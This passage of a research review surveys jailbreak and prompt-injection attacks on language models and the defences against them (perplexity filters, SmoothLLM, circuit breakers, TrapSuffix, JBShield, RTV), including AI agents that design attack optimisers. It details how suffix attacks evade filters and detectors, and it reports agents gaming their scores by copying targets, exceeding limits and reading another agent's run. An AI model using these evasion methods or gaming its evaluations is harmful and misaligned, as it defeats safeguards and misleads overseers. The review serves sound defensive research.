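The first term rewards progress towards the target, the second rewards a token that reads naturally after the text so far, and $w$ sets their relative weight.

This sum lets the attacker influence the next word only where several words are about equally likely. After "once upon a", the word "time" might have a log probability of −0.1 and the next best word −6, so a word that scores 2 points higher than "time" on the first term still loses. After "the", dozens of words might have log probabilities near −4, and a 2-point advantage on the first term would decide the choice.

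Zhu and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 25 others, behind a filter that also flags 10% of ordinary user messages.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Perplexity of the suffix | Success without a filter | Success behind the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| GCG with a perplexity term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| Gradient-based AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

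The suffixes were more predictable than most ordinary user messages, which had a median perplexity of 126. A filter strict enough to bring the attack's success rate below 60% would flag more than 90% of ordinary messages. Some of the suffixes resembled handwritten jailbreaks, for instance by placing the request in a fictional setting, although the search was not given any examples.

On Vicuna, making the suffixes readable lowered the attack's success rate by about eight percentage points. The trade-off was harder on Llama 2, where suffixes with an average perplexity of 225 worked on 11.3% of new requests. When Zhu and colleagues gave the target more weight, success rose to 35.0%, but the average perplexity rose to 769. GCG, which does not optimise for readability, reached 11.7% in the same test, so the readable attack was about as successful even at the lower perplexity.

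### Altering the message and taking a vote

A second kind of defence changes the message before the model answers it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each message, which usually removed the suffix. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of replies to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. Jain and colleagues also tried splitting tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna only to 52%. It also raised the success rate of requests with no suffix from 6% to 11%, evidently because the model's refusals depended partly on the usual tokens too.

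Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, made smaller changes but many times over. They had noticed that GCG suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could bring its success rate below 1%, depending on the kind of change. Their defence works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the message and randomly change a set share of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defender doesn't know where a suffix might be.
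2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Judge whether each reply is harmful, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a random reply from the winning side.

If each altered copy gets a harmless reply with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. But the vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If an attack survives the typing errors nine times out of ten, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the defence succeeds only 0.2% of the time.

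Robey and colleagues turn the formula into a guarantee by assuming that an attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of its suffix change. The guarantee depends on that assumption, which fits GCG's gibberish much better than a readable prompt, because people and language models can both read text with a few misspellings.

Later measurements on Vicuna-13B fit this account. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested both defences against GCG and two attacks that rely on readable text.

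| Attack on Vicuna-13B | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 71% | 9% | 2% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Hand-written prompt with random search | 77% | 77% | 69% |

SmoothLLM did better on Llama 3-8B, where it cut the success rate of the attack in the last row from 85% to 3%. The perplexity filter again had no effect on that attack.

The vote also slows responses, because the model has to answer every copy. Du and colleagues measured an average delay of 39 seconds. Ordinary performance suffers too, a loss that Robey and colleagues describe as modest but not negligible. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the trade-off for character-level changes unfavourable and instead proposes varying the wording of the copies while keeping their meaning.

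### Training the model to withstand attacks

For images, the lasting defence was to train the network on attacks generated during training. An image attack can take as little as one gradient step, but Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation. They therefore trained a language model on human-written harmful prompts instead, mixed into ordinary instructions. GCG's success rate fell only from 96% to 95%, and the model's score on a test of ordinary usefulness fell from 48.5% to 47.4%. When they also trained the model away from harmful replies, it answered almost everything by repeating the same word.

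In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues reduced the computation needed to train a model against real attacks. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of suffixes and uses GCG to improve some of them a little at each training step, instead of starting each attack from scratch. The training helped most against GCG and less against attacks that work differently.

Other researchers attack the embeddings during training, which takes a few gradient steps instead of GCG's long search. A model that withstands these stronger attacks might withstand text attacks too, though only tests with real text can confirm that.

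Circuit breakers (Zou et al., 2024) train the model to redirect the internal activations that accompany harmful content, so that it cannot continue a harmful answer even after starting one. In principle, this should work whatever prompt the attacker uses. But *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler broke both released models 100% of the time with three changes to the embedding attack from the original evaluation. Embedding attacks cannot be typed into a chat box, but a successful text attack followed in October 2025.

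### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 published defences and set out to break each one with an attack adapted to it. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or a standard optimiser with a small budget. The new study put no tight limit on computing power. It used four families of attack:

- **Gradient:** GCG.
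- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model proposes prompts, sees how the defended system responds, and gets further training on the attempts that scored well.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and the program keeps a varied collection of the best.
- **People:** over 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers tested each defence only with the attacks they thought most likely to work. Success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Reinforcement learning succeeded on every request against circuit breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions planted in data. Search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model with similar training, compared with 2% for the usual fixed attacks.

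The prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI assistant carries out tasks and reads text that an attacker may have altered. The next table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The first two defences add reminders or markers to the prompt, MELON compares two runs of the assistant, and the others are filters.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
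|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard would appear perfect if tested only against a fixed attack. PIGuard gave some protection, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. The search succeeded less often when GPT-5 Mini was the assistant, with rates from 47% to 81%. Much of that resistance came from the model, since the search succeeded only 75% of the time with no defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates.

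Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand for tricks that fooled only the automated scoring. In one case, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, but the higher score was not evidence about the defence.

### Gradients and people

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend the other three families instead. Carlini and Nasr had both worked on GCG, so they knew the method. But the study contains little direct evidence for this judgement. The team ran GCG against only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. The judgement is therefore based on wider experience of how slow gradient attacks are and how much tuning they need.

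The contestants and the search both attacked 29 combinations of model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded against every combination, while the search succeeded against 69% of them. The contestants as a group also needed fewer attempts. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs did far better than people.

Pooling the contestants' results gives them a large advantage, because one success among hundreds of people is enough, whereas the search made a single run of at most 800 queries on each combination. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The best individual attackers were therefore roughly level with the search, and a varied crowd did better than either. The crowd is the relevant comparison for a company with millions of users.

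Individual attempts mostly failed. Against GPT-5, around 1% to 2% of the prompts submitted in one challenge worked, with or without the MELON defence. In several challenges the success rate was higher with a defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because they had practised on one before trying the other, rather than because the defence helped the attackers.

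### A model that sets traps for the optimiser

Du and colleagues responded in February 2026 with TrapSuffix, a defence designed specifically against suffix searches. A short extra round of training steers optimisers towards about 100 rare "trap" strings that are useless to an attacker. A search should then either get stuck or produce an easily recognised suffix containing a trap.

One part of the training compares a random suffix $S$ with a version $S'$ that contains a trap. If $\mathcal L$ is the attacker's loss, the penalty is

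$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal L(S')-\mathcal L(S)+\gamma\big),$$

with $\gamma=0.42$. If the random suffix has a loss of 3.0 and the trap version 2.8, the penalty is 0.22, and training continues until the trap looks better by the full margin. Other terms keep the trap from producing harmful replies, steer the gradient towards it, and make the model answer it with harmless text that contains no refusal. An attack that stops at the first reply without a refusal phrase then stops too early.

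Du and colleagues report a 0% success rate for GCG on Qwen2.5-7B, even when the attacker knew every trap, avoided them all and ran for 4,000 steps. This is a more serious test than most defences receive, but GCG was a weak attack, breaking the undefended model on only 28% of requests. Random search with a hand-written prompt broke the undefended model on 94%, but the adaptive tests never used that attack. The test in which the attacker avoided known traps also covered only 25 requests, so the true success rate could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level.

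The overall results also depend on what Du and colleagues count as defended. Across five attacks and three models, 124 of 1,500 attempts (8.3%) produced a harmful reply. They count 109 of these as defended because the prompt contained a trap and could be traced. That leaves 15, or about 1% of all attempts, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as below 0.01%. Tracing may help a company identify an attacker afterwards, but the attacker already has the harmful reply. If the company instead blocked every message with a trap, it would need to know how often ordinary messages contain one. The paper sets its threshold so that up to a fifth of ordinary messages could exceed it.

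Even 8.3% is far below the average of 53% without a defence. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Several separate guard models did at least as well in the same comparison but needed about a thousand times as much extra memory.

TrapSuffix warrants caution because it distorts the loss that an optimiser follows, and most image defences that hindered optimisers in 2018 failed once attackers found another route. Reinforcement learning, human attackers and searches guided by whole replies depend less on that loss. Du and colleagues exclude attacks that work through meaning from the defence's scope.

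### A reported zero that became 46%

JBShield shows that a defence's measured robustness can depend heavily on who designs the adaptive attack. It identifies two directions in the model's activations, one associated with harmful requests and one with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if its activations match both closely enough. Its developers reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3-8B against versions of GCG adapted to the defence, but according to Derya and Sunar they neither described the adapted loss in detail nor released code for it.

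Derya and Sunar therefore wrote their own. When they optimised suffixes only to suppress refusal, between 1.0% and 6.1% of them both escaped detection and produced a harmful reply. That result alone would have largely supported the original claim. When they also optimised against the detector, the average rose to 46.2% over five settings, with a maximum of 53.4%. These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no suffix. In the setting with the highest rate, it produced one for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on about 47% of all requests. Refitting the detector on different numbers of examples did not prevent this. A second part of JBShield, which corrects the activations instead of only flagging the prompt, still let up to 30.7% through.

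Their replacement, RTV, measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens. This gives a list $f$ of 15 numbers for each prompt. It then computes how unusual the list is, compared with ordinary harmless and harmful requests:

$$d=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. For just two unrelated numbers, one 3 standard deviations from its average and the other 4, the distance would be 5. The median distance was 2.7 for ordinary prompts and 7.1 for the suffixes that had beaten JBShield.

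The best attack that Derya and Sunar could adapt to RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They argue that an attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the list looking normal, and that these goals conflict. That is a plausible reason for the defence to hold, but Derya and Sunar designed RTV and measured the 7% themselves, as JBShield's designers did with their 0%. They also cite Bailey and colleagues, who got past earlier detectors that used the same kind of distance.

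### What a claim of robustness must show

Calling an evaluation adaptive is no longer enough, since JBShield's designers also called theirs adaptive. A convincing test needs a published attack that works well on the undefended model, so that its failure against the defence is evidence that the defence works. It also needs attacks that search in different ways, because a defence can stop GCG but not a readable prompt. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to make it easy for others to try. Evaluations should report success rates over all requests, and measure ordinary usefulness and false alarms with the same settings. PIGuard would look much better if one paper measured its security with a strict threshold and another measured its usefulness with a loose one.

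Passing these tests shows only that a defence resists the attacks people tried. A mathematical guarantee can also cover untried attacks, but SmoothLLM's covers only suffixes that stop working once an assumed number of their characters are changed.

Researchers disagree about how strong the imagined attacker should be. Jain and colleagues think it is too demanding to require robustness against someone who knows every weight, because real services keep their filters secret. They also see some value in a defence that makes attacks much more expensive. Nasr and colleagues reply that a few days on rented chips is not a serious obstacle. Their results also suggest that secrecy may not delay attackers for long. The search succeeded against MELON on Llama 3.3-70B 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% with it. The contestants did not know which defences they faced,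 or whether there was one.

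## 2026: Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

*Claudini*, first posted in March 2026 and later revised, used coding agents to design attacks. Coding agents are language models that write programs, run them and act on the results. The agents wrote optimisers (programs like GCG that search for an adversarial string) rather than jailbreaks, and a script scored how well each optimiser searched.

In the main run, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It received the code and results of 33 published attack methods, from the universal triggers of 2019 to RAILS. It then repeated the same loop for 100 experiments:

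1. Read the existing methods and their scores.
2. Write a new optimiser.
3. Run it on a fixed set of training targets with a fixed amount of compute.
4. Read the score, note what to try next, and start again.

The researchers could step in if the agent got stuck or began to cheat. They took the idea from Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" project of March 2026, in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model.

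### Ten random tokens

A jailbreak score depends on the optimiser, but also on the wording of the target, the strength of the model's safety training and the judge. To remove these other influences, the agents worked on a task with no harmful content. The program draws ten tokens at random from the vocabulary, and the optimiser has to find 15 tokens that, as the model's only input, make it output exactly those ten.

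A random target also has no meaning for an optimiser to exploit. An input that produces the target should exist, because there is enough room for an instruction to repeat it, but none of the optimisers found one.

The study's pseudocode averages the loss over the target tokens. A loss of 2.45 therefore corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 9% for those tokens, and a loss of 0.26 to about 77%.

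### Equal compute, and rivals with tuned settings

Every method had the same budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per target. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $n$ tokens, the study estimates

$$\text{forward pass}=2Nn,\qquad\text{backward pass}=4Nn.$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a sequence of 25 tokens (15 input and 10 target), a forward pass takes $3.5\times10^{11}$ operations, so the budget covers about 286,000 forward passes. GCG tests 512 swaps per step, so it can run for about 555 steps. A relaxation that follows one mixture of tokens, with one forward and one backward pass per step, can run for about 95,000. Comparing the two after the same number of steps would give GCG far more compute.

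Many earlier papers also ran rival attacks at their default settings. To measure how much this matters, *Claudini* tuned 25 of the published methods with Optuna, a standard program for finding good settings, using 100 trials for each. With default settings, GCG came eighth of the 33 methods, with an average loss of 4.43 over five models. Tuning lowered this to 3.26, level with the second-best method at its defaults. A new attack could therefore beat default GCG by a wide margin only because its settings were better. *Claudini* recommends that researchers who propose new attacks tune the rival attacks too.

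### A large lead on some models and none on others

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent's best method reached a loss of 0.26 on targets it had not seen during development. On the same targets, the tuned baseline with the lowest training loss reached 2.45, and another tuned baseline reached 2.24. Optuna had 2,500 trials in total, 25 times as many as the agent, but it could only change settings, while the agent could rewrite the method.

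The researchers switched the agent to a new target model whenever progress stalled. The agent ran 19 experiments on Qwen, 44 on Llama 2 and 37 on Gemma-7B. The next table compares its best method with whichever published method, tuned or not, did best on each model. The Qwen figure differs slightly from the 0.26 above because it comes from a different table in the paper.

| Model | Used in development | Best published method | Agent's best method |
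|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2-7B | Yes | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3-8B | No | 2.01 | 0.77 |

Comparing the agent's method with whichever published method did best on each model favours the published methods. Over all five models, the agent's method averaged 1.85 and the best single published method averaged 2.51. But on Llama 2, where the agent ran the most experiments, its method did worse than even GCG at default settings (4.15). The tenfold improvement on Qwen is therefore not typical. The result on Llama 3 is better evidence that the method is a general improvement, because the agent never worked on that model.

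Other agents did the same task on Qwen. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced a method with a loss of 0.24, effectively the same as Claude's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 2.10 without shortcuts and GLM-5.1 reached 3.64. Success therefore depended on the agent, but a cheaper one was enough, since Kimi ran on a $20 subscription and Claude on a $200 one. Each run also needed five data-centre GPUs.

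### From random tokens to a hardened model

The researchers then used the new optimisers to try to make the injection-resistant Meta-SecAlign-70B reply "Hacked". Methods from both Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline. In the March version of the study, the best earlier method reached only 56%, so the revision cut the agents' lead from 44 percentage points to 18. In a separate experiment, agents designed methods that beat the published ones at attacking an open model that screens messages for safety.

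The algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but the optimiser still had to search for new strings using that model's own weights, so this was not a transfer attack like the one Zou and colleagues tried on ChatGPT. The result does show that the agents had not merely fitted their methods to random strings or to the models used in development. Nasr and colleagues had called gradient attacks on text unreliable five months before the study appeared, but in the study such attacks worked every time on a model trained to resist injections.

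The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The researchers fed the optimised token numbers straight into the model, but some of these sequences would split into different tokens if someone pasted them in as text. The attack also had to produce only a single harmless word, a much smaller goal than getting an assistant to send money or change a file.

### Old parts in a new combination

The agents mostly combined published methods and adjusted the settings. Claude first built on GCG, then abandoned that approach. In its sixth experiment, it combined ADC, the relaxation whose mixtures narrow as the attack succeeds, with a trick called LSGM. This combination already had a lower training loss than any tuned baseline.

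LSGM comes from *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-Aligned LLMs* (2024), which used it with GCG. Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to its input, so $y=x+f(x)$. The gradient therefore flows back along two routes, one straight past the calculation $f$ and one through it. LSGM shrinks the second by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. If $x$ and $y$ are single numbers,

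$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\big(1+\gamma f'(x)\big).$$

The result is no longer the true gradient, but it guided the search much better. On Qwen, ADC had a loss of 8.62 with default settings and 5.24 after 100 tuning trials with Optuna. An early version of Claude's combination had a loss of 0.63.

Most of the agent's later versions, including 46 in the line that led to the best method, only changed settings. Kimi separately arrived at the same combination of ADC and LSGM. Its best method and one of Claude's strongest differ essentially only in step size, number of starting points and $\gamma$.

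New ideas were rare and mostly dealt with searches that had stopped improving. One version counted the steps since the last improvement and, if there were too many, replaced some tokens at random. Another returned to the best point found so far before replacing tokens. Neither beat the winner, which had a training loss of 0.12. Their best variants had losses of 0.37 and 0.90.

The agents also did worse when the researchers gave them only GCG instead of the whole library, which fits this picture because they had much less to combine. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm but calls the results a lower bound on what research agents can do. One reason it gives is that every experiment was a complete attack run, while a human researcher would also test half-formed ideas and study individual failures.

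### Agents that gamed the score

Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the random-target task. Its program copied the target into the input before starting the search, which was possible because the input is longer than the target. This gave a loss of 0.04 on unseen targets, the lowest of any method, although the optimiser itself was no better. The researchers told the agent to stop and left the method out of the main comparison. Despite its low loss on random targets, the method did worse than the best tuned baseline on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

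In another run, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions. It then lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each search from the previous winner. The training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the gain did not carry over to unseen cases. GPT-5.5 came across a Claude run on the same computers, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers rewound GPT-5.5's run to before that point.

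These episodes don't undermine the main results, which come from targets and models that the agents could not tune on. But they show that someone has to read what an agent has built before trusting its score.

### Should every defence have to survive this?

*Claudini* argues that a new defence should at least withstand attacks developed by an AI agent, and that a defence which fails has no credible claim to robustness. This rule would make it harder for designers to test their own defence against only a weak attack.

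The closest follow-up is *Heads of Security*, in which Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to their own defence. Five of *Claudini*'s six authors took part, so it is not an independent replication. The defence works inside attention, which a model divides among many "heads" that each take in information differently. It learns how much each head should reduce its attention to untrusted text. The attacker's goal was harder than making the model output a single word. The model had to call a tool of the attacker's choice, and the string had to work as ordinary text.

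They first attacked a defended version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with Kimi's method unchanged. The attack succeeded on 2% of 100 cases from InjecAgent, a set of prompt-injection tests. An agent then spent 50 trials adapting the method to the defence, using six separate development cases. The adapted attack succeeded on 90% of the same 100 cases. A designer who tested only the first attack, the best available a few months earlier, would have reported near-perfect security. Much of the increase came from the attack becoming stronger in general, since success on the undefended model also rose, from 31% to 95%.

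This defence would fail under a literal reading of the rule. Shilov and colleagues instead report how much compute the attacker needed. The adapted attack used about three times as much compute to break half of the cases on their defence as it did on the undefended model or on one trained with SecAlign. This measure is more informative than a pass or a fail because almost any result depends on the attacker's compute budget.

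Choosing the variant with the lowest average loss would also have been a mistake. Its loss was 0.245, but it triggered the attacker's tool call in none of the six development cases. The variant they selected had a loss of 0.344 and succeeded in three. Random-target loss is useful for comparing optimisers, but testing a defence requires counting completed attacks.

The adapted attack was less successful on larger models, which were tested on fewer cases. With 50 times the compute per case, it succeeded on 12 of 20 cases against the undefended Llama 3.3-70B, 7 against the new defence and 6 (30%) against Meta-SecAlign-70B. *Claudini* reported 100% success against Meta-SecAlign-70B, but with a one-word target.

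All these optimisers need the model's weights, and attackers without them may get very different results. Shilov and colleagues tried black-box attacks on the defended GPT-OSS-20B, and the strongest, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, succeeded only 10% of the time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), six black-box adaptive attacks succeeded on average 12.5% and 5.0% of the time on two small models with MetaSecAlign training. *Claudini*'s white-box methods reached 84% to 92% on an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, though again only for the word "Hacked".

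The white-box test is therefore stricter than what many services face, but passing it would not be enough to show that a model is robust, because a gradient search for a fixed target may miss a readable prompt that a person would find.

Agents can also do attack research without gradients. *AutoRISE* (2026) found, in a comparison on a single target model, GPT-4.1, that an agent that could rewrite the whole attack program did best, followed by one limited to a library of strategies and then one that could only tune settings. The paper concludes that defenders should expect attackers to change their methods as well as their prompts.

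Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, used a similar loop to attack Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, each running three different models. Their system had no access to the models' internals. It had to state why an attack should work before trying it, and kept only explanations that repeated tests confirmed. With one attempt per unseen case, attacks built from these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method, *AutoRISE*. But simply replaying the attacks published with the three benchmarks succeeded 37.0% of the time, averaging the paper's figures, and slightly outperformed the new system on one benchmark.
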